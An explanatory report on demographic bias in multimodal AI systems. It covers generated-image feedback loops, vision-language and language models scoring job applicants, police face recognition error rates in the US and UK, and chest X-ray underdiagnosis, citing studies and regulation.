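Here α is the fraction of images that are generated. In the LAION data that Seshadri and colleagues studied, 25% of the engineers were women, compared with 10% in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. If a fifth of the new images were generated (α = 0.2), women's share of engineers would fall to 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 10 = 22%.

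If every later model also drew women at 40% of their share in its training data, and a fifth of each new dataset consisted of generated images, women's share of the data would level off at about 21.7%. If half of each dataset consisted of generated images, it would level off at about 15.6%. The bias would therefore keep growing only if generated images kept replacing real ones.

The effect on neutral prompts could be even smaller. Among the training images whose captions didn't mention gender, 10% of the engineers were already women. Adding generated pictures with the same share of women would leave that figure unchanged.

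Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested part of this loop in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* They used each caption from two collections of captioned images as a prompt for Stable Diffusion, replaced between 20% and 100% of the original images with the generated ones, and trained new models on the results. On the larger collection, with about 2.8 million images, they trained OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

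Bias didn't consistently increase as the share of generated images rose. In searches for the image that matched a caption, OpenCLIP's gap between age groups widened. On one test set, its gap between women and men narrowed, while the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. About half of the comparisons showed no clear trend.

The researchers also trained two captioning models on the smaller collection. To measure bias, they removed words that directly revealed a person's skin tone from the captions, then tested how well a program could still guess it. The score is how much more the model's captions revealed than the original human captions did. For one model, it rose from 1.1 with only real images to 3.1 with only generated ones. For the other, it was 2.2 in both cases. Neither model showed a clear trend for gender.

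Chen, Hirota and colleagues offer two explanations for the mixed results. The original images were already very skewed, so replacing them with other skewed images may have changed little. One set of photographs from the smaller collection had 9,873 images of lighter-skinned people and 1,096 of darker-skinned people. Stable Diffusion also often blurred faces, which may have made gender and age harder to learn. Newer generators draw clearer faces, so any benefit from the blurring may not last.

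The experiment doesn't show whether the loop makes image generators more skewed, because all the new models interpreted images rather than generating them. It also covered only one round of training. Many of the captions specified a person's gender, as in "senior man with a mustache", which constrained Stable Diffusion's output more than a neutral prompt would. Even the larger collection was less than a hundredth the size of the original CLIP's training data. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) simulated several generations of training in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, but they used pictures of digits and objects, so their results provide little evidence about gender or race.

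Human and AI biases could also reinforce each other. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 50 people judged whether the average expression in groups of faces was more happy or more sad. They answered "sad" 53% of the time, when the correct figure was 50%. A program trained on their answers labelled the groups "sad" 65% of the time. New participants initially answered "sad" 50% of the time. When they saw the program's answers, this rose to 56% on average, and reached 61% by the end. There was no such increase when participants saw other people's answers instead.

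The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", it learned to label every face "sad" because that was the best guess. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same small bias, it didn't exaggerate the bias. A slight human bias can therefore become a large one in a program that must pick a single answer. However, the faces differed only in how happy or sad they looked, and nobody judged their gender or race.

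## What happens when these models are used in hiring?

In laboratory tests, adding a photograph to a résumé can change how vision-language models score men and women. In one case, it opened a gap of about seven points out of 100 in men's favour. Most of the changes are much smaller, and they don't consistently favour one group. Little is known about how often employers give such models applicants' pictures.

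### Where pictures enter hiring

An employer might give a VLM a résumé as a page image instead of text. The résumé or an online profile might include a photograph, and some employers ask applicants to record video interviews.

Employers already use AI widely in hiring. In a UK survey cited in *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), 62% of companies said they did. That figure covers AI in general, so it doesn't show how many employers let a model see applicants' faces. *Blinded by Context* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) describes video as a growing part of AI-assisted hiring. It also cites research showing that employers often look at applicants' social media, but that research doesn't establish that a vision-language model judged the pictures.

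The photograph and video experiments below all use invented applicants. Some tests are even less like real hiring. *FairLens* (2026), for example, asks VLMs hiring questions about a photograph and tells them to treat it as "a general snapshot" of a candidate.

### Résumés with and without a photograph

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) created 60,884 synthetic résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. They took each applicant's gender, race, age, state and education from a US census survey of people in that job. They estimated years of experience from a long-running household survey and chose names from official records to match the applicant's gender, age and race. A program then wrote the résumés using fixed rules.

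Most earlier tests changed only the name on otherwise identical résumés. This method shows whether a model reacts to the name, but it leaves out the differences in education and experience among real applicants. PopResume keeps those differences and tries to measure how much each contributes to a gap in scores.

Four language models read the résumés as text. Four VLMs read them as images, first without a photograph and then with an AI-generated headshot of someone in formal clothes. Each model scored the applicant's suitability from 0 to 100.

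Suppose a model scores men two points higher than women on average. The men may have more experience, which an employer can often legitimately consider. The model may also give higher scores to applicants with men's names, or respond to gender directly, for example when shown a man's face. Yu and colleagues separate these causes by considering hypothetical groups. Let *S*(*g*, *q*, *p*) be the average score of applicants of gender *g* who have the typical mix of qualifications for gender *q* and the typical mix of names and home states for gender *p*. *S*(M, F, F) is the average score men would get if they had women's typical mix of qualifications, names and home states.

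- Total effect = *S*(M, M, M) − *S*(F, F, F)
- Direct effect = *S*(M, F, F) − *S*(F, F, F)
- Effect through qualifications = ½ × {[*S*(M, M, F) − *S*(M, F, F)] + [*S*(M, M, M) − *S*(M, F, M)]}
- Effect through proxies = ½ × {[*S*(M, F, M) − *S*(M, F, F)] + [*S*(M, M, M) − *S*(M, M, F)]}

Proxies are details, such as a name or address, that can reveal a person's group. The last two formulas each average two calculations because changing the qualifications may have a different effect depending on whether the names have already changed. The direct, qualification and proxy effects add up to the total effect.

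The table shows some results in points, where a positive number favours men.

| Job, model and format | Total | Direct | Qualifications | Proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers, GPT-4o-mini, text | 0.0 | −0.9 | +1.6 | −0.8 |
| Accountants, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no photograph | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Accountants, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, photograph | +0.8 | +1.9 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
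| Construction labourers, InternVL2, no photograph | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Construction labourers, InternVL2, photograph | +7.2 | +7.4 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

The split can reveal bias that a simple comparison of average scores would miss. In the first row, GPT-4o-mini gave male and female software developers almost the same average score. The men's qualifications earned them 1.6 points more, but the other two effects cancelled this out. At equal qualifications, the model scored men about 1.7 points lower than women.

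Yu and colleagues ran 80 tests for gender or race bias on résumés that stated neither and had no photograph. They found a statistically significant direct effect in 49, when chance would produce about four. They conclude that removing demographic information from a résumé doesn't prevent discrimination, because models can infer that information from details such as names.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the effect counts as direct. Without a photograph, a model can infer an applicant's gender only from the rest of the résumé, so any effect should come through qualifications or proxies. One likely reason is that the researchers simplified the data for their calculation, sorting first names into typically male, typically female and neutral, and merging seven levels of education into three. A model that reacts to differences within those groups would appear to react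 directly to gender.

Names also match gender so closely that few men in the data have typically female names. This leaves little evidence for estimating hypothetical groups such as *S*(M, F, F), so the method may not reliably separate direct effects from proxy effects. This seems to have happened in Gemini's results for accountants with photographs, where the two effects are large and nearly cancel out.

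The same problem affects the results for photographs. Yu and colleagues report that adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 combinations of model and job, but in their gender results the estimated direct effect also shrank in 8 of the 20.

Together, the direct and proxy effects make up the gap between men and women that qualifications don't account for. For construction labourers, the photograph shifted this gap by 6.9 points with InternVL2 and 1.1 points with GPT-4o. The shift was less than 0.7 points in the other 18 cases. Even a small shift could change who gets an interview when many applicants have similar scores.

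The headshots may also differ in ways the researchers didn't control, such as hairstyle or glasses. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have not yet tested whether their method can recover a bias of known size.

### The halo effect

A picture's setting can also influence a model. The halo effect is people's tendency to let a good general impression affect their judgement of unrelated qualities, for example by assuming that a well-dressed person is good at programming. Kim and colleagues tested whether AI models do something similar.

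Researchers wrote applications for three jobs at an invented technology company and removed names and other identifying details. They then added one of 3,000 generated pictures in the style of social media, such as a studio portrait or someone hiking. The pictures showed Black, white and Asian men and women, and each person's face stayed the same while the setting changed. Models rated each applicant on ten questions, and the researchers added up the ratings.

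Most models gave higher total scores when the application included a picture, although none of the pictures showed any job skills. LLaVA-OneVision 72B added 5.7 points for a portrait on a rooftop and 3.9 for a picture of someone hiking. GPT-4o added 1.7 for a studio portrait but almost nothing for a picture of someone enjoying music. InternVL2.5 26B gave slightly lower total scores with every kind of picture. Written descriptions of hobbies generally had less effect, though Llama 3.1 8B took off 4.7 points for baking.

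Kim and colleagues counted a change in score as a halo effect only if the model's written reasons relied on irrelevant material and this statistically accounted for the whole change. This rule excludes some large changes, such as the 2.6 points GPT-4o-mini added for a studio portrait. Those extra points still matter to an applicant.

The researchers compared gender and race in only three small models. LLaVA-OneVision 7B rated men higher than women, by about 0.1 points among Asian applicants and 0.8 among white applicants. Qwen2-VL 7B rated Black applicants highest. A group could also be indirectly disadvantaged if its members were less likely to have professional portraits, but the researchers didn't test this.

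In a smaller test, models saw silent five-second clips of a white man in a video interview. GPT-4o-mini raised its ratings by 2.0 to 2.5 points, depending on whether he was in an office, a house or a café. Because every clip showed a white man, the test did not measure racial or gender bias.

### Names on text résumés

Researchers have tested text résumés much more thoroughly. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

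Across 24,024 pairs of one white and one Black applicant, GPT-3.5 (from 2023) chose only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. White applicants' callback rate was therefore 2.12 percentage points higher, a slightly larger gap than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among large American employers.

Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black applicants, although two of those results could be due to chance given the number of tests. The largest gap was 3.01 points, for Llama 3.1 8B. The other four models showed no clear gap in either direction. The table shows five of the models. A positive number means the model favoured white applicants or men.

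| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that tuning models after the main stage of training reversed the bias. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and didn't compare any model before and after tuning.

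A model that invites more women to interviews could still describe them in stereotyped terms, so the bias may not have simply reversed. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) found that five language models acting as recruiters used more adjectives about warmth for women and more about agency, such as assertiveness, for men.

Average scores for a racial group can also hide differences between women and men. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites an audit using over 360,000 résumés in which leading models gave Black men lower scores but favoured Black women. In the paper's own experiment with six small models, words such as "competitive" and "decisive" in job advertisements lowered the models' recommendations for women. However, this effect depended mainly on explicit labels for each applicant's gender and race, which most real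 résumés don't include.

Tuning may also make different models reject the same people. Bone and colleagues compared ten models before and after tuning, and the share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. An applicant turned down by one employer might therefore have less chance elsewhere, even if other employers use different models. Age accounted for most of the inequality between groups, more than race or gender did.

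These results may not apply to photographs. A model processes a name as text, but a photograph first passes through an image encoder, which may have learned different associations from captioned pictures. Tuning a model to treat names fairly may not change how it responds to faces. A photograph also shows age, attractiveness and clothing, which a name reveals poorly or not at all.

The evidence from photographs is mixed. In PopResume, GPT-4o, when given a photograph, scored non-white applicants 0.4 to 1.0 points higher than equally qualified white applicants in all five jobs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the gap was less than 0.2 points in every job. But in the tests of edited portraits described earlier, Llama 3.2 90B recommended different salaries for people of different races, even though it also received a biography.

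### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 21% of companies let AI reject applicants without human review, then tests how much protection that review provides.

In one experiment, 528 participants each read text résumés for four of 16 jobs and picked three of five candidates for each job. Two of the candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. These four were all men, and their names and student organisations indicated their race. The fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable, to check that participants were paying attention. Participants saw no recommendations for the first job. For the other three, they saw recommendations that they thought came from an AI system, but the researchers had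 set how often these favoured each group.

Participants could pick only three people, so they could not treat the four qualified candidates equally. The table shows how often they picked more white than non-white candidates for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% |
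| Always pro-white | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately pro-non-white | 26% | 25% |
| Always pro-non-white | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people followed its bias almost exactly. They resisted only when it always favoured one group, and they still followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. When choosing candidates for low-status jobs, they followed the most extreme recommendations about 85% of the time.

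Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as low quality still partly followed them. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates, the share of these participants favouring white candidates for high-status jobs fell by about 45 percentage points. Taking an implicit association test before choosing seemed to make choices about 13% less stereotyped, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

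The experiment's design probably made people more willing to follow the AI than they would be in some real decisions. The candidates were equally good, so participants had no strong reason to reject its advice. They had only four minutes per job, and most weren't experienced recruiters. But real recruiters often have to choose quickly between similar candidates, and the experiment suggests that a human reviewer can't be relied on to remove a bias in those cases. The experiment didn't use photographs, so it doesn't show whether people would notice the bias more easily if they could see the applicants.

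### The law in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Under its disparate-impact doctrine, a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it disproportionately excludes a protected group. An employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. This is why Yu and colleagues separate qualifications from proxies, although a court would not have to accept their division.

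A common first check is the four-fifths rule, which flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 70%, so the employer would have to justify the result. The rule can miss small but consistent biases. GPT-3.5's racial gap of 2.12 points would fall below the 80% threshold only if fewer than 10.6% of white applicants got a callback.

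The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, is retreating from this approach. By October 2026, it had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In July, it had voted to propose ending employers' reports on the demographics of their staff, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Without those reports, the agency would have less data for spotting unequal hiring. The law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in the 2026 fiscal year, a number similar to the previous year's but part of a longer decline.

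Title VII remains in force when guidance is withdrawn, so applicants can still sue. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a major supplier of hiring software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't decide whether the claims are true.

Gao and colleagues note that New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions. But an audit that compared only average scores would have missed GPT-4o-mini's lower scores for equally qualified male software developers.

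### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies AI for recruitment as high-risk, and the European Commission's online guide to the law gives CV-sorting software as an example. Providers of such systems will have to document how they manage risks and data, and make human oversight possible. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that oversight will achieve little if reviewers just follow the AI's recommendations.

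These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them. They will apply to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The rules will apply to high-risk AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The delay happened partly because European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies can use to show compliance. They published the first, on quality management, in October 2026, and are still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments mostly delayed the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems without removing them.

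Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited emotion recognition in workplaces, which could affect software that claims to read applicants' feelings in video interviews. The Act also prohibits using biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics. A vision-language model that scores résumés with photographs might do neither of these things but still score applicants differently because of their faces.

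## What happens when they are used in policing?

Face recognition searches have led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States. In an official British test, the software that police use to search custody photographs wrongly matched Black women far more often than white people. This evidence comes from dedicated face recognition systems, not from general multimodal models that describe or draw people.

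### Three different uses

A face recognition program converts a photograph of an unknown person into numbers, compares them with the numbers for photographs of known people, and lists the closest matches. It doesn't describe anyone or answer questions. British police forces mainly buy this software from companies such as NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

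Police could instead use a vision-language model to describe people in surveillance or body-camera footage, or to flag someone as suspicious. Face recognition error rates can't predict how well it would do this, because there is often no correct answer to whether someone "looks suspicious", as there is to whether two photographs show the same person. Some of the CLIP models described earlier labelled Black men as criminals more often than white men, but that test used studio portraits. In footage, poor lighting, a hood or the neighbourhood might also affect a model's output.

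An image generator could draw a suspect from a witness's description. If the witness remembers only a young man in a hooded top, the generator still has to give him a skin colour, a nose and a hairline, and audits show that such choices are often skewed. A photorealistic picture also makes every feature look equally certain, whereas a sketch artist can leave a feature vague. The public could then report someone who matches details that no witness saw.

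### Why rare errors matter in a large search

A police search compares one face with millions, whereas unlocking a phone compares the face in front of the camera only with the owner's stored face. A false positive in a police search puts an innocent person on a list of possible suspects.

Suppose police search a database of 19 million photographs for someone who isn't in it. If each comparison independently has the same small chance *f* of a false match, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^19,000,000.

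| Chance of a false match per comparison | Average false matches per search | Searches with a false match, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.019 | 19 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.19 | 173 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.9 | 850 |

If the middle row applied to white men and the last row to Black women, the software would be very accurate for both in a single comparison. But a search for someone who isn't in the database would produce a false match 17% of the time for a white man and 85% of the time for a Black woman.

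In a real search, the risk of a false match also depends on how many people in the database are of the same sex, race and age as the person being searched for, because most false matches are between people who share these traits. Police can reduce false matches by requiring a higher similarity score before the program reports a match, but the program will then miss more of the people who are in the database.

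### Tests in the United States

The best-known evidence on group differences comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which in 2019 published tests of many companies' face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates, which measure how often an algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person, often differed by a factor of less than three.

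NIST tested face recognition searches on 1.6 million FBI mugshots and found more false positives for African American women, according to *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019), infoDOCKET's reprint of the agency's announcement. But the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that the most accurate search algorithms had "undetectable" differences in false positives between demographic groups. The risk to a particular group therefore depends heavily on which product a police force buys.

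NIST still tests new algorithms and last updated its main demographic tables in March 2025. Its *FRTE Demographics* explains that false negatives often result from poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures of people with dark skin. False positive rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, so better cameras alone won't solve the problem. One possible cause of these differences is that a group was scarce in the training data.

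The gaps can still be very large. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports that the top system in March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. But this ratio compares two extremes among the 50 combinations of region, age and sex in NIST's tables, and is much larger than the ratio between typical groups. The tables measure one-to-one comparisons. NIST expects the differences to carry over to searches that compare a face with each photograph in turn, but some search algorithms work differently and need separate tests.

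### The British police database

UK forces share the Police National Database, which includes about 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software that searches the database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, who stated their own gender and ethnicity. It then searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of women and men from three ethnic groups. "Asian" here mainly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background.

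With no minimum similarity score, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. To measure false positives, the laboratory removed each volunteer's photograph from the database, so any match was false. The table shows how often the software found people who were in the database and how often it falsely matched people who weren't.

| Minimum score | Right person found | False match: White | Asian | Black | Black women |
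|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a minimum score of 0.80, the false positive rate was more than 100 times higher for Black people than for white people. That ratio is imprecise because the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate, which probably reflects only one or two errors. The difference between the groups is still far too large to be chance. Lowering the minimum score to 0.70 reduced the ratio to about four but widened the gap from 5 percentage points to 39, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to how many people the bias affects.

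As in *Gender Shades*, reporting results by race alone would have hidden much of the pattern. At 0.80, the rate for Black men was 0.4%, so Black women account for nearly all of the excess among Black people. Among Asian people, the rate was higher for men (5.3%) than for women (3.0%), though that difference could be due to chance.

The strictest setting (0.90) removed false positives in the test but created a racial gap in missed matches. The software missed 13% of Black people who were in the database, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people.

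These rates can't be applied directly to police work. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, while police often search with blurred security footage. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, so the same minimum score would produce more false matches.

### Who appears on the list by mistake

A false match harms someone whose custody photograph looks like the unknown person in the security footage. Most people wrongly listed as possible matches belong to the same demographic group as the person police are looking for, so who police search for also affects who is wrongly listed.

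The laboratory estimated this effect by weighting its searches to match the gender and ethnicity of people arrested in England and Wales. The table compares those arrests with the false matches that ranked first and scored at least 0.70.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false top matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
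| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women's share of the false matches was about nine times their share of the arrests. The imbalance may be smaller in practice, because the test database contained as many Black women as white men. A database with fewer Black women would contain fewer similar faces to match by mistake.

When the laboratory instead ran equal numbers of searches for all six groups, white men's share of the false matches was only 4%. It concluded that the mix of people police search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does. Even an algorithm with equal error rates would put more innocent people from a group on the list if police searched for that group more often.

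### A stricter setting, reversed after a month

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* cites internal documents showing that the National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the minimum score. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

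Nobody has published how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the minimum score from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches, which would suggest that most of the matches police lost were wrong. But correct matches from blurred footage score lower than those from clear photographs, so police may also have lost many real leads. Comparing a sample of the lost matches with the outcomes of the investigations would help settle this.

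The government and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which minimum score police now use. But the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, reports in its *Summary* (2025) of the test that at the police setting, the software finds a person who is in the database more than 99% of the time. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a minimum score of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rates differ sharply between groups.

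### Wrongful arrests and the part played by officers

A false match leads to a wrongful arrest only if officers act on it. In one American case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking after face recognition software misidentified her. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* points out that surveillance footage showed the suspect wasn't pregnant. Officers therefore already had evidence that should have ruled her out.

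The federation counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. The real number may be higher, because the federation can count a case only if someone discovers that a face match was involved. Determining how often searches lead to wrongful arrests, and whether the rate differs by race, would also require knowing how many searches police made for each group.

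British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, according to documents Wilding and Boffey saw. It isn't known how many people the police questioned after a false match. The police and crime commissioners, who oversee forces, also knew of no harm in any individual case, but said this was "more by luck than design", the journalist Tom Quinn reported.

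The Home Office relies on two human checks. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then reviews the match alongside other evidence. The operator may make the same mistake as the software, because the software selects people who look like the suspect. Evidence of where the person was at the time of the crime is a better test because it doesn't depend on the resemblance.

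British inspectors found in November 2026 that some officers relied on possible matches without enough further checks, according to CaraComp. They also found that forces didn't always record their searches, which makes it harder to trace how someone became a suspect. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, though that figure doesn't show how many of the matches were correct.

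Live face recognition cameras scan passers-by and compare them with a watchlist, so a false match can affect someone who has never been in custody. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says that London police detained him for 30 minutes after a false match while he proved his identity. He wasn't arrested, so a count of wrongful arrests would not include his case.

In March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition. According to the University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, tests published in 2023 found no statistically significant differences by race, age or gender in the London system's false positives when the minimum score for a match was 0.6 or higher. That is reassuring, but a test that produces very few false positives has little power to detect a difference between groups. Scores from different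 products aren't comparable, so 0.6 here isn't necessarily a looser setting than 0.8 in the Cognitec test.

Face recognition can cause similar harm when private security uses it. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used it to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl after false matches. Federal regulators noted that false matches were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

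### New software and new rules in Britain

After publishing the test in December 2025, the Home Office said that police had reissued their training and guidance, and it asked the inspectorate to investigate. The country's data protection regulator, the ICO, complained that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after auditing several forces, the regulator warned that a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest.

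Cognitec said the police were using an old version of its software and that later versions had greatly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office chose to replace the software. The laboratory also tested an Idemia algorithm intended for a new national service. Within a range of settings, the algorithm found everyone who was in the database and returned no false matches for any group, as reported in Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

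This improves on the Cognitec software, which avoided false matches only by missing 8% of the people it should have found. But software that makes no errors in a test can still make them in real searches. Cognitec's software also had no false matches in 3,914 searches at its strictest setting, which is compatible with a true false-match rate of up to about 0.08%. If the comparisons were independent, a rate of 0.08% when searching 180,000 photographs would rise to about 8% when searching 19 million.

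The government had expected a replacement to be in use during 2026. In November, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described a new algorithm as "without bias" but said that forces could not start introducing it until 2027.

The same announcement set out plans for a new law that would require independent testing of police technologies for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using a technology if the force broke the rules. The government would also write a legal code of practice for police and a separate one for businesses such as shops. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the law will cover other public bodies too.

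Supporters of police face recognition point to results such as 173 arrests during a six-month trial of fixed live cameras in Croydon, south London. Some opponents would object even to unbiased software. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) restates the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, that police use of the technology is too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate. Testing for bias can't resolve this disagreement, because the two sides differ over how much power the police should have to identify people.

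## What happens when they are used in healthcare?

In tests on chest X-rays, a vision-language model missed disease more often in women, Black patients and younger adults, and its miss rates varied more between groups than radiologists' did. Newer chat models show little difference in accuracy when only a patient's stated race or sex changes. All these tests used stored images or invented patients, so they don't show whether anyone received worse care.

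### Missed disease on chest X-rays

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* found that programs trained to read chest X-rays wrongly called ill patients healthy more often for Black and female patients than for white and male ones. This mistake, known as underdiagnosis, is dangerous because, according to the paper, the patient then gets no treatment when they most need it.

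Those programs learned from X-rays labelled with diseases. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether VLMs, which can learn without such labels, have the same problem. The study mainly used CheXzero, a version of OpenAI's CLIP trained further to match X-rays with doctors' reports. CheXzero checks for pneumonia by comparing an X-ray with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia".

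The tests used about 859,000 X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Only the two largest datasets, MIMIC from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford, included patients' race.

Three radiologists had also read 666 of the CheXpert images, and CheXzero performed about as well as they did or better. Its AUC was between 0.92 and 0.94 for three conditions. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But CheXzero's rate of missed disease differed much more between groups than the radiologists' did, especially between white men and Black women.

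Yang and colleagues report p-values as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶ for this comparison. These values are a poor measure of how certain the result is, because they probably come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same images and would shrink further with more resamples. Only about 5% of all CheXpert images show Black patients. If the 666 test images had the same mix, about 36 would show Black patients and perhaps 15 would show Black women, not all of whom would have the condition.

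In the much larger MIMIC dataset, CheXzero wrongly reported "no finding" more often for patients who were female, Black or aged 18 to 40, and more often still for Black women. Age made the biggest difference. Among women with an abnormality, the error rate was about 20 percentage points higher for those aged 18 to 40 than for those over 80.

The Spanish dataset allowed comparisons by gender and age for 48 findings, but not by race. The rate of missed findings differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 findings, with the largest gap, 24.1 points, for multiple nodules. The rate differed between the youngest adults and people over 80 by more than 20 points for 45 findings.

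Groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. This pattern could arise if CheXzero gives young adults lower scores for disease because they are less often ill. With one cut-off score for everyone, it would miss more young adults who are ill and wrongly flag fewer who are healthy, even if it could tell ill people from healthy people equally well at every age. A lower cut-off for young adults would reduce the misses but cause more false alarms.

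The labels may also hide some bias. In MIMIC, software extracted the diagnoses from doctors' reports. If doctors missed a disease more often in one group, the test would count CheXzero as correct when it missed the same cases.

### How can an X-ray reveal race?

CheXzero received only the X-ray and a sentence about a disease, not the patient's race. But a scan can contain this information. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained programs to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task radiologists generally consider nearly impossible. They then tested whether an obvious clue could explain the programs' success.

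| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 at most |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 at most |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |

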